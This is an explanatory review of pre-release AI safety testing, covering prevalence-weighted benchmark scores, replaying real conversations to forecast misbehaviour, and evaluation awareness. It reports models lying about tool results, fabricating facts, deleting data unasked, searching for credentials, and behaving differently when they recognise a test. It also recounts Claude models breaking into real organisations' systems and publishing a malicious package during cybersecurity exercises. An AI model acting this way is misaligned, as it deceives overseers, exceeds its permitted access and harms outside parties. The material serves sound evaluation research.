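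The type of task also matters. *SimulatorArena* reports that simulators with profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles rated assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. But Kantharuban and Mueller found that documents from conversations with RealUserSim differed from the matching human ones by 4.9 to 6.1 points on a ten-point quality scale. The difference was 2.2 to 3.6 points for CUE, and 0.9 to 1.5 points between two people doing the same task.

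### The people were playing a part too

Most of these comparisons use role-players as the standard for simulators. Bean and colleagues' participants had scripted illnesses, and the τ-bench participants had scripted orders. Even a simulator that matched these participants perfectly might not match real users.

Real users might have more trouble or less. A customer who has lost money may get angrier than a paid participant, which would make the simulators look even more cooperative. But real customers don't have to learn someone else's request from a page of instructions, so they may make fewer mistakes about what they want.

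For the medical line, role-players would still be a useful step beyond simulated callers, because they would leave things out and misunderstand advice in ways the developer hadn't planned. But they would not show how a frightened man describes his wife's collapse. Once the line is in use, the developer will have records of what real callers said and can test a new version by replaying the openings of those conversations.

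## Do pre-release tests forecast how often a deployed model misbehaves?

The developer of the medical line can't predict how many calls in every 100,000 will go wrong from a failure rate on chosen inputs alone. If a tester collects 500 difficult prompts and a model fails on 200 of them, the failure rate is 40%. Replacing half of the prompts with easy ones would lower it to about 20%, although the model hasn't changed. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester also needs to know how common such prompts are in real use, as in the example of the panicking callers.

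*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* applies the same multiplication to benchmark scores:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model refuses, so the term in brackets is its failure rate.

Suppose a model fails in 2% of conversations on a topic that comes up once in every 100 conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are on that topic and 20 fail. The same model fails in 40% of another kind of conversation, but only one conversation in a million is of that kind, which adds 0.04 failures per 100,000 conversations. The second failure is 500 times rarer in use, despite its higher rate in testing.

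The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 safety benchmark and prevalences from WildChat conversations.

| Category | Test requests not refused | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

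The model did almost equally badly on violence and sexual content, but the estimated failures differ almost tenfold. The formula can't change which of two models looks safer within a category, because it multiplies both failure rates by the same prevalence.

The estimates depend on some strong assumptions. The formula treats the benchmark's requests as typical of what real users ask in each category, but they may be more blatant or extreme. It also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, although SALMONN 7B's replies to emotional voices often neither refused nor gave harmful help. The paper acknowledges that WildChat is a biased sample and presents the numbers as an illustration of how much prevalence matters, not as precise estimates.

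The number of users matters too. In another illustration, the researchers tested how chatbots respond to teenagers who describe a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both replied inadequately 12.5% of the time, but the estimated monthly exposure was about 20 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because far more people use ChatGPT.

### Replaying real conversations

Prevalence weighting only covers categories that someone has thought to test. Deployment simulation starts from an unselected sample of real conversations instead. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure in five steps:

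1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check each new reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the replies for new kinds.
4. Use the share of replies with each misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same checks on the new model's real replies and compare.

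The method needs no simulator to invent what the user says. But it tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't show what the user does with that reply. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, many people failed to pick out the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions, and a replay would miss that kind of failure. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting the model's misbehaviour, not how well users fared.

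The method was tested on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Of the 20 categories tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing a tool's results.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also left out business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply to a large part of ChatGPT's use, but not all of it.

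GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies both before and after release. Using the same checker makes the comparison fair, but a forecast can then look accurate when both it and the measured rate are wrong. If the checker never detects a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the measured rate for that lie will both be zero.

### How well did the forecasts do?

For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which are not strictly pre-release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made the forecasts retrospectively.

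The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers 27 forecasts, one for each of nine kinds of disallowed content at each of three launches.

| Size of the real change | Deployment simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
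|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Deployment simulation did much better on the larger changes, which matter most when deciding whether to release a model. Across all 20 categories, it was right for 84% of the larger changes. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer can't tell which forecasts to trust with 92% confidence.

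The 92% also comes mostly from the retrospective forecasts. For GPT-5.4, only four of the nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right.

Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties, meaning the test forecast no change from one model to the next. All three came from its extremism prompts, which no model failed. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 replies per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Excluding those ties, Challenging Prompts was right 7 times out of 10, compared with 9 out of 10 for deployment simulation.

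The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Challenging Prompts doesn't give a rate directly, so Williams and colleagues estimated one from the relationship between its scores and real rates in earlier models. Deployment simulation was closer to the true rate than this estimate for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4.

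For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, which led to an estimate of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The true rate was 11.4, and deployment simulation had forecast 12.0. Deployment simulation's overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat it as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

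### Did it beat assuming no change?

A developer can also forecast without running any test, by assuming each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results didn't support it (p = 0.66).

The table shows six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

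| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent. The rate had more than tripled, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But the simulation also suggested that fabricated facts would become much less common, and they actually became more common.

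To score the forecasts, the researchers used this measure of error for each category:

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked, and K is the number flagged. The loss is small when the observed count is unsurprising given the forecast. Deployment simulation had the smaller loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly larger.

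Three categories largely determined that average, so another launch could easily give a different result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counted almost as heavily for it. The simulation's advantage over doing no test at all is still unproven, but that doesn't mean the simulation adds nothing.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates had changed more. Its forecast was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But the researchers grouped the categories by how far the new rate was from the previous one, so the previous rate was bound to look like a bad forecast in the first group and a good one in the second.

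They also report a correlation of 0.91 between the forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three launches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others at every launch, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

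The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. It suggested that the problem had almost disappeared since the previous model, but the rate had tripled.

Calculator hacking is also the best example of the method finding a new kind of misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that automatically searching simulated replies would have found it before the release. The same method could therefore have discovered this behaviour at one launch and badly underestimated how often it occurred at another. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but one known success is little evidence of how much such a search would miss.

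### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because users start sending different messages, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does. To separate these, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- the rate in real use
- the rate when GPT-5.4 replied again to openings from its own real conversations
- the rate when GPT-5.4 replied to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the original forecast.

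The first two involve the same model and the same mix of conversations, so a difference between them must come from the simulated environment (or from chance). The last two involve the same model and environment, so a difference between them comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

forecast ÷ actual rate = prompt error × environment error

Suppose the actual rate is 40 per 100,000. Replaying the model's own conversations gives 20, because the replay environment halves the rate. Replaying older conversations instead gives 30, because they raise that result by half. The forecast is 0.75 times the actual rate, and it looks fairly good only because two larger errors partly cancel out.

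For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without environment error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because a developer can improve software more easily than predict what users will type. Forecasts for later models will be needed to show whether the fix worked.

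The full comparison needs the new model's own conversations, so it can only be done after release. Before then, a developer can measure environment error by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model. If the simulated rate of a misbehaviour is far from its known real rate, the new model's forecast for that misbehaviour deserves little trust.

Prompt error wasn't negligible either. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions during that time may explain some of this variation. Still, the variation suggests that a developer should replay the most recent conversations, which Williams and colleagues didn't do in their main forecasts.

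### Selected prompts or invented prompts?

Real users wrote the prompts in both tests, so the 92% and 54% are not a comparison of natural and staged inputs. Challenging Prompts differs from the simulation mainly because OpenAI selected its prompts for difficulty, so the result is better evidence about the effect of selecting prompts than of inventing them.

The way test inputs are selected can hide either an improvement or a decline in a model's behavior. Like OpenAI's set of users' recordings, Challenging Prompts concentrates on older models' weaknesses and may miss new ones. With GPT-5.4, help with violent crime became less common in real use, but the model did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the challenging prompts in that category.

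Williams and colleagues use Challenging Prompts to represent traditional tests, and expect it to forecast about as well as prompts that testers write themselves. That is plausible, but they did not check it by making forecasts from invented prompts. A fairer test of invented prompts would be to take a random sample of users' messages, have people or a language model write new messages on the same subjects, and compare the forecasts from the two sets. Invented prompts that matched the real mix of subjects might forecast quite well.

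Invented tests do have one known disadvantage here, since models recognise many of them as tests but rarely mistake replayed conversations for tests.

### Models that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can edit files or send messages. A developer can't let an untested model act on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent.

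At first, a judge model comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, which is better evidence than the judge's inability to tell the sessions apart.

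OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both selected tests and a simulation, which give very different results for the same two models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one selected test, the models attempted extremely difficult hacking tasks with an easier target nearby that they weren't allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

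In the simulation, both models continued the same 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's continuations (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Astra looks safer on both tests, but its rate in the simulation was still about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, whereas the other test suggests that the problem has disappeared. Astra also searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation.

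These results are compatible because the tests cover different behaviours in different situations. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult conversations don't represent average use. It also describes the simulation as evidence about use inside the company, since outside users will give the model different tasks.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to reject bad versions of its customer service agents early, which only requires showing that a failure is possible. Developers can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, with made-up responses from any tool that would change a customer's records. These simulations have caught faulty tool calls and a badly configured server. They can't show how the bank's real systems would respond, so Nubank relies on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

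### Can outsiders make forecasts?

Only the developer has the private conversations that these forecasts use. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with public conversations from WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

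| | Recent ChatGPT conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the forecast rate | 1.75 times | 2.44 times |
| Available to outsiders | No | Yes |

WildChat was also right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when predicting which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. That accuracy is too low to settle a close comparison.

The rates are more impressive given that the conversations were two years old and users had been talking to much weaker models. Using WildChat, an outside auditor with no access to ChatGPT's records could still roughly distinguish misbehaviours that occur in a few replies per 100,000 from those that occur in a few hundred per 100,000. WildChat is more valuable to outsiders than to the developer, who can get similar information from the previous model's rates, which outsiders usually don't have.

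Auditors also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This matters for misbehaviours such as fabricating facts, where the checker looks for signs that the model knew its answer was false. Without the chain of thought, the average error for such categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat may be less useful for testing other companies' models, because its conversations all come from people using OpenAI's. It also consists of ordinary chat, so it is of little use for forecasting how agents that use tools will behave. Replaying its conversations still has an advantage over multiplying a benchmark score by WildChat's prevalences, because the auditor doesn't have to assume that the benchmark's prompts resemble real ones.

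### Failures too rare to replay

Deployment simulation can find only what happens in the sampled conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, where the expected number of cases is 0.1. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Rare failures still matter because so many people use these models. The failure with a rate of 0.04 per 100,000 conversations looked negligible, but it would occur 400 times in a billion. If each case gave someone working help with a weapon, it would be far more serious than a common failure such as rudeness. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts will rarely show up in testing but almost certainly will after release.

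Selected prompts are much better at finding these cases. If a tester writes or collects 50 examples of the one-in-a-million conversation, a model that fails in 40% of such conversations will fail in about 20 of them. The tester learns that the failure exists and can check whether a new version fixes it. OpenAI built the test with the forbidden target after a real security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that incident, OpenAI's earlier models had been working on similar hacking tasks. A random sample of ordinary conversations might never have recreated that situation.

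A developer can also estimate a rate from selected inputs if they know how much the selection favoured risky cases. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future work. Suppose the medical line has records of a million calls, 2,000 of which mention a collapse or chest pain. The developer replays all 2,000, along with 10,000 chosen at random from the rest. The assistant makes a serious mistake in 100 of the risky calls and one of the randomly chosen calls.

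The risky calls make up 0.2% of all calls and fail 5% of the time, which adds 10 failures per 100,000 calls. The other 99.8% fail 0.01% of the time, which adds about 10 more. About half of the expected failures would therefore come from calls that nobody had thought risky. The estimate for that half is very uncertain because it depends on a single mistake, but a test with only the risky calls would have left those failures out.

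Sometimes the input is common and the harmful reply is rare. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely 999,999 times and dangerously once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such probabilities by first making an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful replies more often. They then use importance sampling, which counts each harmful reply according to how likely the original model was to produce it:

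weight of a reply = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

For instance, if the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original model is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original model's rate is one in a million. The tester can estimate that rate from a few hundred replies instead of many millions, as long as the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful reply as the original.

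Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they study models partway between it and the original. They create these by mixing the two models' logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. With a small model, Qwen 3 4B, their method needed one-thirtieth as many replies as ordinary sampling. Both approaches estimate how often the model responds badly to a given input, so a tester still has to find out how often users send that input.

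Even carefully sampled old conversations can't cover everything. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, few users will have asked for it yet, so testers have to invent the requests. The medical line has the same problem before launch, when there are no calls to replay. It will have the problem again if the developer later lets the assistant send ambulances, because past callers were talking to a system that could only book appointments or fetch a nurse.

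## Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test?

A test can give misleading results because its inputs differ from what real users send. This can also happen with identical requests, if the model recognises the test from other cues and answers differently.

Suppose a tester for the medical line repeats a real caller's words exactly but registers the caller as "Test Patient 14". If the assistant takes more care when it sees such a name, it may transfer the tester to a nurse but offer the real caller an appointment on Thursday. The measured failure rate would then be wrong even for that kind of call, so correcting for how common such calls are wouldn't help.

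Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. "Recognise" here means only that something in the model's output or internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. Researchers may ask the model whether a conversation is a test, or check whether it mentions a test unprompted or changes its behaviour. A model may identify every test when asked and still treat testers the same as real users, and then the test results are still valid.

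### Telling tests from real use when asked

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The models could often tell, and they could also distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau credit that paper with introducing the term "evaluation awareness".

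*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 500 chat transcripts and 37 smaller open models. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the original study, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

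Williams and colleagues got much clearer results with GPT-5.2. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included maths competition questions, coding tasks and scenarios that check for scheming. Judging by its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

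However, the real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, so GPT-5.2 could have identified the coding tests simply because they weren't ordinary chats. Distinguishing them from real coding sessions would have been harder.

Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones. On this measure and two others, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, so GPT-5.2 took at most about 14% of them for tests. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, whereas in a forecast a new model continues an older model's conversations and might recognise the replay from the older model's style. We also can't attribute deployment simulation's better forecasts of large changes to low evaluation awareness, because the Challenging Prompts it outperformed were written by real users too.

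Nayan and colleagues tested how much this ability depends on format. They used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that some test prompts looked casual and some real-use prompts looked like a benchmark. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on the chat transcripts to 0.508, hardly better than guessing. These models are small, and GPT-5.2 might rely less on format, but its mistakes with schoolwork suggest that it has the same weakness.

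Making the setting more realistic may not be enough to hide a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, rather than how realistic the scenario was. For the medical line, adding a crackling phone connection may not disguise a test call if no real patient would make that request.

### Mentioning a test unprompted

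A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore had monitors search GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit thoughts that it was in an alignment test, which checks for misbehaviour such as deception. The monitors also searched for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario.

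| What the monitors found | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit thought of an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of cases, although it could identify nearly all the tests when asked. Metagaming was far more common, and a monitor that searches only for words like "test" would miss much of it.

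Some evaluators already discount results because of such remarks. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for its model Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The scenarios were all variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment for a similar reason. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

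When a model's reply doesn't mention a test, it is hard to tell whether the model recognised one. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, three times each, and at least 93.9% of every model's replies showed no sign of test awareness. Yet in all six models, a linear probe could separate benchmark prompts from real WildChat prompts better than chance. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the reply mentioned a test, with a correlation below 0.19. The models may have recognised the tests without saying so, or the probe may have detected some other difference between the prompts. Similarly, a probe that can separate synthesized from human speech doesn't show that the difference matters to the model.

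Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrate this more directly in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained two models to use Python type hints, which are harmless notes in computer code, more often in tests than in real use. When they suppressed every mention of testing they could detect in one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests. In the other model, the gap was 65.3 points. The experiment shows that a model can treat tests differently without mentioning them, but not how often ordinary models do, because the researchers trained these models to behave differently in tests.

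### Does the behaviour change?

To answer this question, researchers have to change whether a model interprets a request as a test while keeping the request the same. The simplest way is to tell the model whether it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added statement about the situation.

| Added statement | Harmful requests the models complied with |
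|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader lowered compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling the models that the situation was real lowered it slightly more. Either statement may have made the models more cautious, so the first drop doesn't show that they behave better because they recognise a test.

In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues described the same task to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as either real or hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one. The model mostly gave ambiguous answers instead, so compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%). A developer who counted only refusals would think the model had become more dangerous. Other models complied more when the task was hypothetical. In the experiment with 35 models, this framing raised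 Qwen2-7B's compliance with harmful requests by 30.1 percentage points.

*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, also told models explicitly that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. This greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. Again, the statement may have worked partly as a warning to be careful.

The exact wording of what a model is told about its situation also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when it recognises a test. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The weaker effect makes sense because a developer can also test a deployed model.

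Researchers can use steering instead of changing the prompt. They find a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with tests, then strengthen or weaken it while the model writes. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* shows that this can make a model act as if it were deployed, using a model that had been trained to behave differently in tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from 2025. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering away from test awareness also raised the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out, from 20.1% to 41.8%, but it lowered the share in two other models. Steering towards test awareness raised the share in all three, perhaps because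 they treated the tasks as a harmless exercise.

Steering may change more than test awareness. A model made less likely to recognise a test may also become less likely to recognise a user's bad intentions, and it would then misbehave more in real use as well. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites earlier work in which directions for suppressing test awareness overlapped with directions for the user's intent. It also cites a case in which unrelated directions had as much effect as the intended one.

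Zhuang and Aranguri sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts that often made it mention testing. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. But the prompts that look most like safety tests may also be the ones it would refuse anyway.

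To check whether thinking about a test changes compliance, researchers took replies that hadn't mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a thought about testing, and let the model continue. Compliance differed by 21.9 percentage points depending on whether the thought was about testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions or its ability to refuse. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which thought raised compliance, so the size of the effect is more informative than its direction. Both thoughts were about tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how behaviour differs between tests and real use.

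The wider literature is divided. Heidari and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* and *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. The effect varies in size and direction between models, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every safety score.

Even when a model does behave differently in a test, it may be trying to give the tester the expected answer rather than hiding bad intentions, though the test result is misleading in both cases. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic made them better at detecting test cues. Strengthening features related to sycophancy also raised one model's test awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did.

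### Mistaking real systems for a test

A model that mistakes a real system for a test can cause real harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment of the first three. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

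Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and when security scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. To check, it showed the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

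Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, and changed the evidence it saw. With added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. It stopped pursuing the original upload only when a line explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those runs.

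If Anthropic had looked only at what the model wrote in these reruns, the edited evidence would have seemed to work very well. A developer who makes a test more realistic therefore needs to check whether the change affects what the model does, as well as whether the model calls the test realistic.

A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated doesn't explain every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided it was using a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

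Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't predicted any of this. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It has since simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

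The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. They might have stopped if the systems had been real, or they might have written the same thing and carried on, as Mythos 5 did. The recreated test can't show which they would have done, because the harm in it is never real.

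## How can natural inputs be collected and labelled?

The developer of the medical line could avoid many of the problems with staged tests by using recordings of real callers, but would first have to obtain the recordings, choose which to use and decide what the assistant should have done in each call. Speech researchers have worked on similar problems for decades because they wanted recordings of spontaneous emotion. They weren't building safety tests, so most conclusions about the medical line drawn from their work are inferences.

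### Sources of unrequested emotion

Broadcast archives are convenient because the recordings already exist. Jürgens and colleagues took their 80 fragments of emotional speech from radio interviews. In *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) list a similar collection, VAM, with 48 minutes of speech from 47 people on German television. They warn that programmes about relationship problems may lean towards negative emotion, so the choice of programme partly determines which emotions researchers find.

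Call-centre recordings are a closer match for the medical line, because callers want something from the person or machine they are talking to. CEMO, a French collection, has 20 hours of speech from 688 people. *EMOVOME* (Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues, 2024) describes two English collections, one of calls to people and one of calls to a machine. Both contain mostly neutral speech, and public access to them is restricted, so outsiders can't easily check the labels.

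Researchers can also ask volunteers to phone an automatic system. *From emotion to interaction* (Batliner, Hacker and colleagues, 2004) used 270 calls to SympaFly, a flight-booking line. While engineers were improving the system, the share of successful calls rose from about 30% to more than 90%. The system was real, but the recordings are staged because the callers had no trip to make, even though nobody asked them to act emotional.

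*Whodunnit* (Batliner, Steidl and colleagues, 2011) describes FAU Aibo, a collection of Wizard-of-Oz recordings of children directing Sony's robot dog. The children believed that the dog obeyed their voices, but a hidden operator made it perform a fixed series of actions. In some tasks, the dog ignored them and walked straight to a "poisoned" cup that they were supposed to keep it away from. The researchers had to annoy the children without making them give up, which limited how angry the children would get.

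MSP-Podcast comes from 6,007 podcasts whose licences allow others to share and edit them. Two other collections in the table take a different approach to the problem of recording people.

| Collection | Size | Speakers | Who labelled it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SympaFly | 270 calls | Volunteers with a flight to book | Two people, who then agreed on one answer | Real need, strong emotion |
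| FAU Aibo | 8.9 hours | 51 children aged 10 to 13 | Five linguistics students | Adults, real stakes |
| MSP-Podcast | 409 hours | At least 3,641 people on podcasts | 13,205 online workers and 75 students | Private talk, noisy recordings, very short replies |
| Switchboard-Affect | About 25 hours | Paid volunteers talking by phone | 29 trained raters | Strong emotion |
| EMOVOME | 999 messages | 100 WhatsApp users in Spain | Two psychologists and three other people | Noisy messages, and any the speakers kept back |

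### Strong emotion is rare

The SympaFly callers took 6,865 turns. The labellers heard panic in six of them and anger in three. In FAU Aibo, the students labelled each word, and most of them agreed on "angry" for only 84 of 48,401 words and on "neutral" for 39,169.

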